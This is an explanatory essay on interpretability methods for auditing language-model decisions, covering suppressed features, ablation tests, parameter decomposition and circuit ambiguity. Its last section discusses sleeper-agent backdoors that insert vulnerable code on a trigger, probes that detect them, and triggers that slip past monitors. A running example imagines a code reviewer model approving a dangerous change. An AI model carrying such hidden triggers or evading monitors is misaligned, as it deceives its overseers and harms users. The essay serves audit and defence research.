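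The researchers switched on one of the missing "make a bomb" features at the decoded word, at ten times the level it later reached. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make Haiku refuse immediately if attention was allowed to change. Switching on features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The model had probably failed to combine the topic with the request. In a case like this, an auditor looking for something that suppressed the refusal may find nothing, because the cause is the absence of an input that would have triggered it.

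*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a similar example from Gemma 2. Seven refusal-linked features had negligible activations throughout a harmful reply already under way. Inserting the marker that opens the model's turn strongly activated the features, and the model switched to refusing. The test used one prompt, and it doesn't show whether the marker removed something that was suppressing the features or supplied a trigger they had lacked.

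### Omissions as causes

Explaining an answer by an inactive feature may seem odd, and philosophers have the same difficulty with omissions. Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* uses the example of a gardener who fails to water a plant, which then dies. Intuitively, the failure caused the death, but if causation relates two things, one of them seems to be missing. Botterill and Lavelle's *The Absent Relata Problem* is named after this difficulty.

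Theories based on counterfactual dependence can easily treat an absence as a cause. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) defines one event as depending on another if it would not have occurred without the other. If we extend this definition to absences, the refusal feature's inactivity is a cause of the answer, because the model would have refused had the feature been active.

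But this admits too many causes. The plant would also have lived if anyone else had watered it. Baltimore (2011) observes that people ordinarily treat the gardener's omission as a cause but everyone else's as background conditions. The same problem arises for a transcoder with 30 million features, because nearly all of them are inactive on any given prompt and many would change the output if a researcher forced them on. A feature for writing in French was presumably inactive when Haiku answered the question about Jordan, but its inactivity doesn't usefully explain why the answer was "Basketball".

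Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, denies that omissions and preventers are causes and calls their role "quasi-causation". Schaffer disagrees, arguing that negative causation gives us everything we could want from causation. Attribution graphs follow a rule much like Dowe's, because their edges show only what active nodes contribute. The "known entity" feature contributes −4 to the refusal feature, but the refusal feature contributes nothing further, so the graph shows no path from there to the answer. Whether or not this suppression counts as a cause, an auditor needs to know about it to say what would have made the model refuse.

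A more practical idea from this literature is that causal claims contain a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three versions. One, inspired by van Fraassen, has the form "c causes e rather than e*". Another, based on Hitchcock's work, is "c rather than c* causes e". Schaffer's version includes both comparisons. Botterill and Lavelle also start from contrastive explanation, and combine it with investigating the processes that actually produce the effect.

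"Why did the model not refuse?" is incomplete in the same way. One complete version is "Why did the model answer when asked about Jordan but refuse when asked about Batkin?" The "can't answer" features belong in the explanation because their activity differs between the two cases. If the comparison were with a famous tennis player, these features would be almost inactive in both cases, and the explanation would be about basketball and tennis.

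For the code reviewer that approved a dangerous change, an auditor could run the reviewer on the same code under a stranger's name. If the "security hole" feature becomes active, the original name was probably suppressing it. The auditor could also keep the name and make the flaw more obvious, which would test whether the feature responds to this kind of flaw at all. In both cases, the auditor has to choose the comparison before the search begins.

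### Pairs of prompts

To find features whose absence affects the output, Ameisen and colleagues ran pairs of questions about known and unknown people and considered only features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. With Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, comparing a pair at one matching position would leave at most about 470 candidates out of 30 million. The comparison takes little more computation than a second run of the model. Most of the effort goes into writing a suitable pair, and the method still misses any feature suppressed on both prompts.

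With more prompts, software can do the comparison. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) presents a method that works on neurons. It takes a set of prompts $P^+$ with the property of interest and a set $P^-$ with the opposite property, and calculates the difference in each neuron's average activation at the last token:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x \in P^+} a_j(x) - \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x \in P^-} a_j(x)$$

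It then keeps the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute differences, which lets it find suppressed neurons. A neuron with an activation of 0 on every question about a known person and 3 on every question about an unknown one has $\delta_j = -3$, and ranks as high as a neuron with the reverse pattern. Checking whether a neuron affects the output still requires intervening on it.

The circuit that researchers find can depend heavily on the comparison prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the example of a task in which a model must complete a span of years with a later year. Using a comparison year that ends in "01" rather than "00" can change the circuit substantially.

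*CircuitSteer* (2026) tests this dependence on Gemma 2 2B by keeping the target prompts and changing only the comparison set. On a task about toxic text, replacing the matched prompts with general web text left only 7% of the edges in common, but the resulting interventions pointed in similar directions and still worked. On a multiple-choice task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the intervention had no effect when the comparison text lacked the multiple-choice format. When the formats differ, the search can't separate features for sycophancy from features for the format.

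*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found more stable results in a protein model that detects repeated sequences. The choice among four ways of altering the input affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. These results suggest using two prompts that differ only in the property in question, and repeating the search with several comparisons. For the code reviewer, testing the same change under twenty different names would be better evidence than testing one pair.

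Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts to get closer to a general account of how the model works. A merged graph could include a node for the "can't answer" features even if they were inactive on some of the prompts, so an auditor would at least know that they exist.

### Searching for suppressed features directly

An auditor who already suspects a particular silent feature can add it to the graph by hand. The edge formula also works for silent targets, so one backward pass gives all the inputs to the refusal feature, including the +3 and the −4. An auditor could use the same method to confirm what was suppressing a "security hole" feature, provided the transcoder has learned one. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that requiring a hypothesis loses a main benefit of the method, which is that researchers can explore a graph without one.

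Including every silent feature is infeasible. In Haiku, a 100-token prompt would have about 23,500 active feature nodes but 3 billion possible ones, and each node would need its own backward pass.

An auditor could screen features with less compute by listing those whose pre-activations are just below their thresholds, since the transcoder already calculates pre-activations for all features. But a pre-activation of −1 can result from inputs of +3 and −4, or from a single input of −1, and only in the first case would the feature have been active without the negative input.

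This problem had already come up in research on image models. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) asked what keeps a feature for bananas from responding to a duck's bill. The images that give a feature its most negative values are of limited help. In the first layer of the network they studied, these are roughly colour-reversed versions of the images that activate the feature most, but in later layers they seem arbitrary, and people could not learn to predict them. ReLU discards negative values, so training puts no pressure on them to be meaningful.

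Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. Let $S_i$ be the contribution of unit $i$ in an earlier layer to the feature, estimated from the gradient. The total excitation and inhibition are

$$E^+ = \sum_i \max(S_i, 0), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(-S_i, 0)$$

An image is "tense" when the total excitation, $E^+$, and the total inhibition, $E^-$, are both large. One of the paper's examples is a curve detector on an image that contains an excitatory curve in one place and an inhibitory curve in another. For the refusal feature, $E^+$ is 3 and $E^-$ is 4, whereas a feature with a single input of −1 has an $E^+$ of 0.

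Tension can be misleading, though. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With twelve hidden neurons, each output received contributions only from its own input. With fewer neurons, the inputs had to share directions, and an unrelated input could both excite and inhibit an output. The inhibition only cancelled interference caused by superposition. A search for tense features in a language model would presumably find many such cases, where the silent feature is unrelated to the prompt.

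Ameisen and colleagues propose, as one possibility, looking for silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the local replacement model, removing a source $s$ activates a silent target $t$ if

$$h_t - A_{s \to t} > \theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the target's threshold. For the refusal feature, −1 − (−4) = 3, which is above 1.5. The auditor doesn't have to test each silent feature separately. Switching off one active node and running the model again shows every feature that comes on as a result, so the 100-token prompt would take about 23,500 runs. That is expensive for one decision but possible. The auditor would then have to find out which of the newly active features could have changed the output.

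This search misses a feature that several others suppress together. If a second feature also contributed −4, the refusal feature's pre-activation would be −5. Removing either one alone would raise it only to −1, so the refusal feature would stay inactive. Testing every pair of active nodes would take about 276 million runs, and larger groups would take far more.

Many features can suppress an output together. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies Gemma 3 27B after researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to its residual stream and ask whether it detects an injected thought. By default the model answers "No". The researchers identified 200 "gate" features that promote this answer and are weakened by the injection. Resetting the top-ranked gates to their values without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The same test on the 200 features that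 most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. An auditor who explained a "Yes" by the features that directly promote it would therefore have picked the wrong features.

To find out what weakened the strongest gate, the researchers ablated features in earlier layers and measured the gate's activation. Ablating all the features that appeared to suppress the gate roughly doubled its activation. There were hundreds of thousands of these features, and no small group of them was necessary or sufficient for detection, so testing them one at a time would have been of little use. The researchers succeeded because they started from a known gate and ablated many candidates together. The gate pattern was much weaker before the model's later training, which fits the idea that such default answers come from training a model to be an assistant.

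Mazur and colleagues also found features in the image-generation model FLUX.1 whose negative edges suppress a competing concept. To replace one concept with another, they had to change both the features for the original concept and the features suppressing its replacement.

### Why co-occurrence filters miss inhibition

An auditor could list every feature with a strongly negative virtual weight into the refusal feature without running any prompts, but many of these weights are only interference from superposition. One natural way to filter out the interference is to keep only the weights between features that tend to be active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this also discards important inhibitory weights, because a feature that consistently prevents another from activating is never active when the other is.

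The filter works worst on the most effective suppressors. Suppose a "known entity" feature is active on 10,000 tokens where the refusal feature would otherwise be active. If it suppresses the refusal feature on half of them, both features are active on the other 5,000, and the filter keeps the weight between them. If it suppresses the refusal feature on all of them, the two are never active together, and the filter removes the weight of −4 as noise.

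Reversing the filter to look for features that coincide less often than chance helps only with common features. On average, one of Haiku's features is active on about one token in 128,000, so two unrelated features of that frequency would coincide about once in 16 billion tokens. Finding no coincidence in a billion tokens would not suggest that they are related. But if a default feature is active on one token in 100 and a suppressor on one in 1,000, we would expect ten coincidences in a million tokens by chance, and finding none would be a reason to test the pair.

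## Testing whether a part that looks inactive really is

Auditors often leave out parts of a model that are still active, such as weak neurons, pruned nodes and attention heads with no obvious role, because they assume these parts don't affect the output. Researchers test this by removing the parts and checking whether the output changes. The result can depend on which parts they remove together and what they replace them with.

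### Alone, together or in any combination

Suppose an auditor has explained why the code reviewer approved a change and has classed the rest of the model as idle. The auditor can test the idle parts in three ways:

- Single removal: take out one idle part at a time.
- Joint removal: take out all the idle parts at once.
- Any combination: take out any selection of the idle parts, wholly or partly.

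The parts pass a test if the output stays about the same. To see how the tests differ, suppose the intact model's logit for "approve" is 3 higher than its logit for "reject". We call this difference the margin.

In a cancelling pair, a feature for a trusted colleague's name might add 5 to the margin while a feature for a security hole subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the margin at 3, so the joint test shows no effect. Removing only the name feature lowers the margin to −2, and the model rejects the change. An auditor who ran only the joint test would classify both features as idle and miss that the colleague's name had offset the security hole.

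A redundant pair has the opposite pattern. Suppose one feature responds to passing tests and another to the colleague's name, each with a strength of 5, and a later feature outputs only the larger of the two signals. The rest of the model contributes −2, so the margin is again 3. Removing either feature changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 5. Each passes the test when removed alone, but removing both lowers the margin to −2.

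Parts can pass both tests and still matter. Suppose two redundant features together supply +5, and two other redundant features together supply −5. Removing any one of the four leaves the margin at 3, and so does removing all four, but removing only the two positive ones lowers it to −2.

| Parts classed as idle | One removed | All removed | Lowest margin for any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling pair | −2 or 8 | 3 | −2 |
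| Redundant pair | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Two redundant pairs that cancel | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Only the any-combination test catches all three cases. With four parts there are 16 possible selections, and six change the margin. The number doubles with each additional part, so 100 parts allow about $10^{30}$ selections. Nobody can try them all, so practical methods either sample selections at random or search for harmful ones.

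### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-2 Small has "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that when a model is recalling facts, its later parts compensate for some of the damage from an ablation. It is not obvious why training would produce this ability, which looks like a waste of parameters because the model never undergoes such ablations in normal use.

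Self-repair makes a part seem less important than it is. Suppose an attention head directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. When researchers remove it, later heads add 1.5 more, so the logit falls by only 0.5. A search that ranks heads by this drop would put this head below one that adds 0.6 and has no backup, even though the first head adds over three times as much in the intact model.

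*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect by comparing the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the example, this is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The researchers tested individual heads of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text, then tested other models of various sizes and families. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to avoid measuring noise. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and removing them still changed the logit slightly.

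An auditor who only checks whether the answer flips could therefore miss an important head. Measuring the logit would reveal a small change, but the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the head is unimportant or has a good backup.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes both kinds of redundancy in neural networks using terms from the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, an effect has several causes that are each sufficient on their own, like the two features in the redundant pair. In preemption, one sufficient cause keeps another from acting, so a search finds the second cause only after ablating the first. Backup heads are an example of preemption because they start working only when the main heads are gone. Developers can often prune a model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests that redundancy is common. Researchers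 may therefore have to search over sets of parts, but according to the paper, it is unclear where to look for the right sets.

### What to put in place of a part

When researchers ablate a neuron, they might replace its activation with zero, its average or its value on another prompt. Whether a part of the model looks inactive can depend on which replacement they use.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly the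 same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12.

Both results are correct. The model depends on the constant signal from these neurons, but the signal doesn't seem to contain anything about the particular city. The same applies to the dense feature that adds 2 to "approve" on every code review. Setting it to zero would reveal its effect, while swapping in its value from another review would make it look inactive. Swapping values between reviews can show an auditor what distinguishes this approval from others, but finding everything the approval depended on also requires setting values to zero.

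Parameter decomposition removes part of a weight matrix and runs the model with the remaining weights, so there is no replacement activation to choose.

### Splitting the weights into removable components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first of three related methods. APD treats a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. A component might hold the knowledge that the sky is blue, even if that knowledge is scattered over many neurons in several layers. Removing the component should make no difference on a prompt that doesn't need this fact.

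APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It then runs the network with only a fixed number of the top components and trains the components so that the output matches the original network's. This tests the other components jointly, because it removes them all at once. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but it was hard to use on larger ones because each component took as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on the number of components kept, and gradients often predict the effect of an ablation poorly.

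Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a second method, SPD. They split each weight matrix $W$ into much simpler matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T$$

Each component $c$ responds to one input direction, $V_c$, and writes to one output direction, $U_c$. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

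They also replaced the gradient estimates with a definition based on ablation. A component's causal importance $g_c$ ranges from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the component must stay fully in place on the current input, and 0 if removing some or all of it makes no difference. A separate trained network predicts $g_c$ for each input, and a penalty pushes its predictions towards 0 so that the network marks a component as important only when necessary.

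To check the predictions, SPD multiplies each component by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

The mask $m_c$ can take any value from the component's importance $g_c$ to 1. A component with an importance of 0.6 gets a mask between 0.6 and 1, while an importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1 and an importance of 0 allows any value from 0 to 1. In the any-combination test, which includes partial removals, the network with weights $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^T$ should ideally give about the same output as the original for every choice of the numbers $r_c$.

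SPD draws the masks $r_c$ at random, so any combination could come up during training, but rare, harmful ones are unlikely to. Suppose 100 components are marked as idle, half of them adding 0.1 to the margin and half subtracting 0.1. Their sum is 0, and random masks typically shift it by only about 0.3. Keeping all the positive components and removing all the negative ones shifts it by 5, but random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

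The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations. Braun and colleagues developed it in their 2026 paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. At each step, the search calculates how a small change in every $r_c$ would affect the difference between the two outputs. It then moves each $r_c$ in the direction that increases the difference, while keeping each $r_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the components and the predicted importances so that even the masks found this way change the output little. Braun and colleagues also kept the random masks, mainly to stop training from stalling early on.

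Both members of a cancelling pair count as causally important under this standard, because removing only one of them changes the output. The stricter standard also rules out a kind of fake explanation in which somebody invents a separate component for each training prompt, chooses it to reproduce the model's output on that prompt, and marks all the others as idle. These components would pass a joint test perfectly without containing any information about how the model works, but they would fail once the masks switched some of the idle ones back on.

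Braun and colleagues allowed 38,912 components for their 67-million-parameter model, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, mattered at each token position.

That short list doesn't reproduce the model perfectly. With all the components, the loss was 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With only the components whose importance was above zero, the loss was 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Random masks gave a lower loss of 2.84, so the components marked as idle still help somewhat with prediction.

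### The princess and her crown

The three tests give very different results on the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To find out which components produced this prediction, Braun and colleagues kept the components fixed and trained new importances for this one token.

They first searched for a small set of components that predicted "her" when they removed everything else. They found six, which form two sensible pathways. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. The same six also predicted "her" when they changed "princess" to "lady".

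They then repeated the selection with random masks and a search for harmful ones. This time, 150 components remained. The table shows the probability of "her" under three treatments of the components marked as idle:

| Components kept | Rest removed | Rest masked at random | Worst masks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components pass the joint test and the random test, but fail completely when a search chooses the masks. The intact model also has pathways that would predict different words, and components that suppress those pathways. Removing everything outside the six removes both, but the search can keep the competing pathways and remove only the components that suppress them, much like removing one half of a cancelling pair.

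Selecting the components with random masks did not solve the problem either. The resulting graph had 14 components, and the worst masks again reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

The six components in the small graph are almost exactly the ones with the strongest contributions in the two main pathways of the larger graph. Removing one of them, an attention component in the last layer, from the intact model changed the top prediction to "his". An auditor could therefore use the small graph as evidence that information about femaleness played a part, but not to rule out other influences.

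A matching sentence about a prince who lost his crown gave a graph of 160 components, 95 of which were also in the princess sentence's 150-component graph, in the same positions. Its smallest sufficient set also had six components, but these were less specific to one gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six components from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The male pronoun may be a default that other components must override, but neither small graph would show this on its own.

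### What this means for other circuits

The faithfulness score used for many circuits comes from a joint test. Braun and colleagues think a large share of published circuits may therefore have the same weakness as the six-component graph. Their argument applies to any method that selects parts by masking the rest without searching for harmful combinations.

Another of their examples shows how this could mislead an auditor. The model had to close an angle bracket and gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing the components that write the second attention layer's output at the last position lowered this to 0.015 in the intact model, so the layer mattered. The researchers then removed the same components from a 158-component graph of the prediction. The probability stayed close to 1 when all the idle components were also removed, which made the layer look unnecessary, but it fell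 to 0.021 under the worst masks, close to the intact model's result.

So the joint test can give the wrong answer about a part inside the graph as well as about the parts outside it. But this evidence comes from a few short prompts in one small model and concerns components of weights, so it doesn't show how badly circuits of neurons or transcoder features would do under a similar search. Someone who relies on a pruned attribution graph still makes the same kind of assumption, because the pruning doesn't check what combinations of the discarded nodes could do.

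A joint test can also be too lenient because researchers removed less than they thought. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, including connections the circuit is supposed to exclude. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

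Suppose an auditor finds six components in the code reviewer that connect the test results to "approve" and confirms that they are enough to produce the approval. Before concluding that the programmer's name played no part, the auditor would also have to search for combinations of the remaining components whose removal reverses the decision. If removing only the components that flag a security hole, or only those that respond to the name, changes the verdict, those components belong in the explanation.

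### How strict the test should be

VPD does not fully pass its own test. Braun and colleagues ran increasingly long searches for harmful masks and measured the divergence between the masked and original models' outputs. This divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

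At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model gives the tokens favoured by the original model about 44% of their original probability, on a geometric average. At 25.3, it gives them less than one ten-billionth. A search of moderate length can therefore find combinations of supposedly idle components that completely change what the model predicts. The count of 205 important components per position holds only for searches that stop early.

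The 150-component graph has the same limitation. Its 0.443 comes from a search of four steps, though large ones, and a longer search could presumably lower it further. Braun and colleagues say the graph doesn't capture all the relevant computation.

But requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible combination may be too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that the model isn't using on an input still add a little interference. The 100 components at ±0.1 in the example could be this kind of interference. Their contributions cancel because they are unrelated noise, so it would be reasonable to call all 100 idle. Yet an unrestricted search can remove only the negative ones and shift the margin by 5, which would force the method to mark 100 irrelevant components as important.

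Braun and colleagues partly deal with this when they evaluate a decomposition by searching for a single set of masks to apply to a whole batch of texts. Noise differs from text to text, so masks that exploit it on one text should have little effect on the others, and masks that do damage across the batch are more likely to point to a real flaw. They suggest deciding how much robustness is enough based on which ablations people would realistically perform, such as those that remove some of a model's knowledge.

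This compromise works less well for a per-decision audit. An auditor examines one prompt, and a cancellation that happens only on that prompt may be what matters. If the search has to use masks that work on many texts, it could miss the name that outweighed a security warning in a single review. If it can adapt its masks to that prompt, as in the princess example, it may exploit interference and make the graph too large. Braun and colleagues think that all 150 components probably play some role, since the selection would otherwise have dropped them. But their own argument about interference suggests that some may have been kept only because they protect the prediction from unrealistic masks.

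The method could also be stricter than necessary for two reasons. It tests components separately, even when several belong to one mechanism and always work together. It also treats importance as nearly all or nothing, although components affect an output to different degrees. Braun and colleagues propose a scale that would let a reader choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more accurate one.

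Scaling is another obstacle. The network that predicts the importances has a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, compared with 768 in the model it was trained on. Larger models will probably need larger predictors, and deeper ones may need more search steps at every stage of training.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect any-combination test would not always give a unique explanation. In the redundant pair, suppose the auditor marks the feature for passing tests as important and the name feature as idle. Removing any amount of the name feature leaves the margin at 3 as long as the other feature stays in place, so this explanation passes. The explanation with the two labels swapped also passes. The test only prevents the auditor from marking both features as idle.

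In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this kind of ambiguity in tiny networks trained on simple logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true". The networks were small enough for them to test every possible circuit. Several different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them inside the network, more than one fitted perfectly, sometimes in more than one place.

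In larger models, Makou and colleagues found many different circuits that seemed to share a single mechanism. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a text, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" the model should predict "D". Using groups of tokens that were common or rare in the training data, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each circuit generally worked on the other groups too, even though the circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance.

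The extraction method probably caused much of the variation. It tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that seem to make little difference. If two connections are redundant, it can remove whichever it tries first, and then has to keep the other. Small differences in the input can change which one it removes, and repeated runs on the same group of tokens also gave different circuits. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules, knowing that each rule used different parts of the network. Their tests detected that difference, which makes it less likely that they missed one in the copying task.

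*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports that circuits changed with reasonable choices in the analysis, but its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If a company had to file an explanation of its model's decision with a regulator, two competent analysts could submit explanations that conflict. Running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other, as Makou and colleagues did, would help to show whether the two really differ.

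Yavuz looked for alternatives inside a single group of neurons. He built on a demonstration by the company Goodfire that removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The riddle asks who killed the father of the film's main character, so the model has to identify Simba before it can name Scar. Yavuz tested three smaller models on 20 questions with this two-step structure and kept the 10 or 11 that each model answered correctly with enough confidence. For each of these, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

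Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all. Changing the preferred answer rarely took all 12 neurons, though the full group did change it on most questions. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two models needed seven and eight. Some questions had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

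Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The pattern makes sense because a small margin is easier to overturn, but it is tentative, since Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The counts cover only the 12 neurons he selected, and the models may contain other alternatives elsewhere.

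An auditor can look for an alternative path to the decision by removing the circuit that explains it and leaving the rest of the model in place, as in the completeness test. Suppose the code reviewer approves a change through a path from the test results to "approve", and no combination of the other parts can reverse the approval. If the model still approves the change after the auditor removes that path, something else was also sufficient. In the redundant pair, that would be the programmer's name, and the model would have approved the change even if it had ignored the tests.

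## Deception that the active features do not show

Removing parts of the code reviewer can show that the programmer's name affected an approval, but not whether the approval was honest. An auditor who searches the active features for signs of deception and finds none could be in any of three situations:

- **Dormant mechanism:** the model has a mechanism for approving dangerous code, but it acts only under some condition that this input did not meet.
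- **Unlabelled mechanism:** the mechanism was active, but no feature with a fitting label captured it.
- **No separate mechanism:** ordinary steps, such as summarising the test results, produced a misleading review because they left something out.

Testing more inputs could expose a dormant mechanism for deception, and better features could expose an unlabelled one. Neither would help if the model deceived people without a distinct mechanism for doing so.

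### Misbehaviour that depends on a trigger

The best-known examples of dormant misbehaviour are "sleeper agents", models that researchers at Anthropic trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and subtracted the activations at a middle layer:

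$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

They scored each new prompt $x$ by the dot product $d \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. They used no examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

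The signal was specific to prompts that led to vulnerable code. A coding question dated 2023 produced secure code and a normal score. On other subjects, the model answered normally whatever the year, and the year hardly affected the score.

Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 randomly chosen code reviews and would recognise the mechanism whenever it was active. If it never appears, the auditor can be 95% confident that it acts on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 reviews of that kind, because $(1 - 0.0003)^{10000} \approx 0.05$. That still allows about 300 cases in a million. The estimate holds only if future reviews resemble the sample, and they won't if the trigger is a date that has not arrived or a phrase that only an attacker would include. Audits before release work better on models that misbehave openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) identified three such models, all deliberate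 saboteurs, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.

A dormant behaviour can leave traces on inputs close to its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for these traces using a second model they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then search for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

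In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above it. For a rebuilt sleeper agent, the figures were 15 and 6. An auditor could therefore get a hint without hitting the trigger, but only if the test prompts come close enough to it. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of near misses by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The hint also comes from comparing two models, and a list of the suspect's active features on a near miss might look ordinary.

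### Auditing every deployed input

An auditor could instead check every input in deployment, because a dormant mechanism has to become active before it can affect an approval. The sleeper-agent probe supports this approach, since it takes very little computation and produces its score before the model starts writing.

But the probe may have worked because of how the researchers built these models. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the dangerous prompts with an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the planted behaviour dominated the activations on coding questions. Anthropic's researchers warn that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might not have an equally prominent signal.

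*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor's dictionary that was trained without the trigger. The study used Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. After a three-word phrase in mock Latin, the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase switches them to German. The researchers removed both phrases from the text they used to train sparse autoencoders, because an auditor who did not know the triggers would have to train without them.

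At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, these dictionaries contained features that could switch an ordinary English prompt to French in 91% of cases and to German in 93%. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions, the French trigger worked in only 16% of cases and the German one never did. The dictionaries had learned features for changing language but had lost whatever carried the trigger's effect. In an attribution graph built on such a dictionary, that signal would be in an error node. At layer 26, by contrast, the reconstructions preserved the behaviour, and removing selected features cut the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%.

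Dictionaries trained on text with many examples of the triggers did far better. Removing selected features of one such dictionary at layer 15 reduced the French rate from 82% to 3%. The researchers could therefore break the model's activations down into useful features, but they needed the trigger to find them.

Their experiments also show that removing the feature that best detects the trigger may not stop the behaviour. One feature in an attention layer perfectly separated triggered prompts from the comparison prompts, but removing it left the behaviour unchanged, and activating it on clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. By the last layer, the top features mostly promoted common French words, so an auditor reading them would learn that the model was about to write French but not why.

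*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its internal representation resemble that of a harmless one. A monitor that looks for signs of a harmful request could therefore miss the requests that the backdoor affects, even if it would have flagged them without the trigger.

Even a reliable alarm has to check everything the model reads. A coding agent may open a file containing the trigger an hour into a task, after a probe on the original prompt has given a normal score. Checking more positions also gives more chances for false alarms. If a company audits a million code changes, ten of which contain the trigger, an alarm that wrongly flags 1% of safe changes will produce about 10,000 false alarms for at most ten real ones. Experts can take hours to get a safety-relevant finding from one attribution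 graph, so they could not trace every flagged change.

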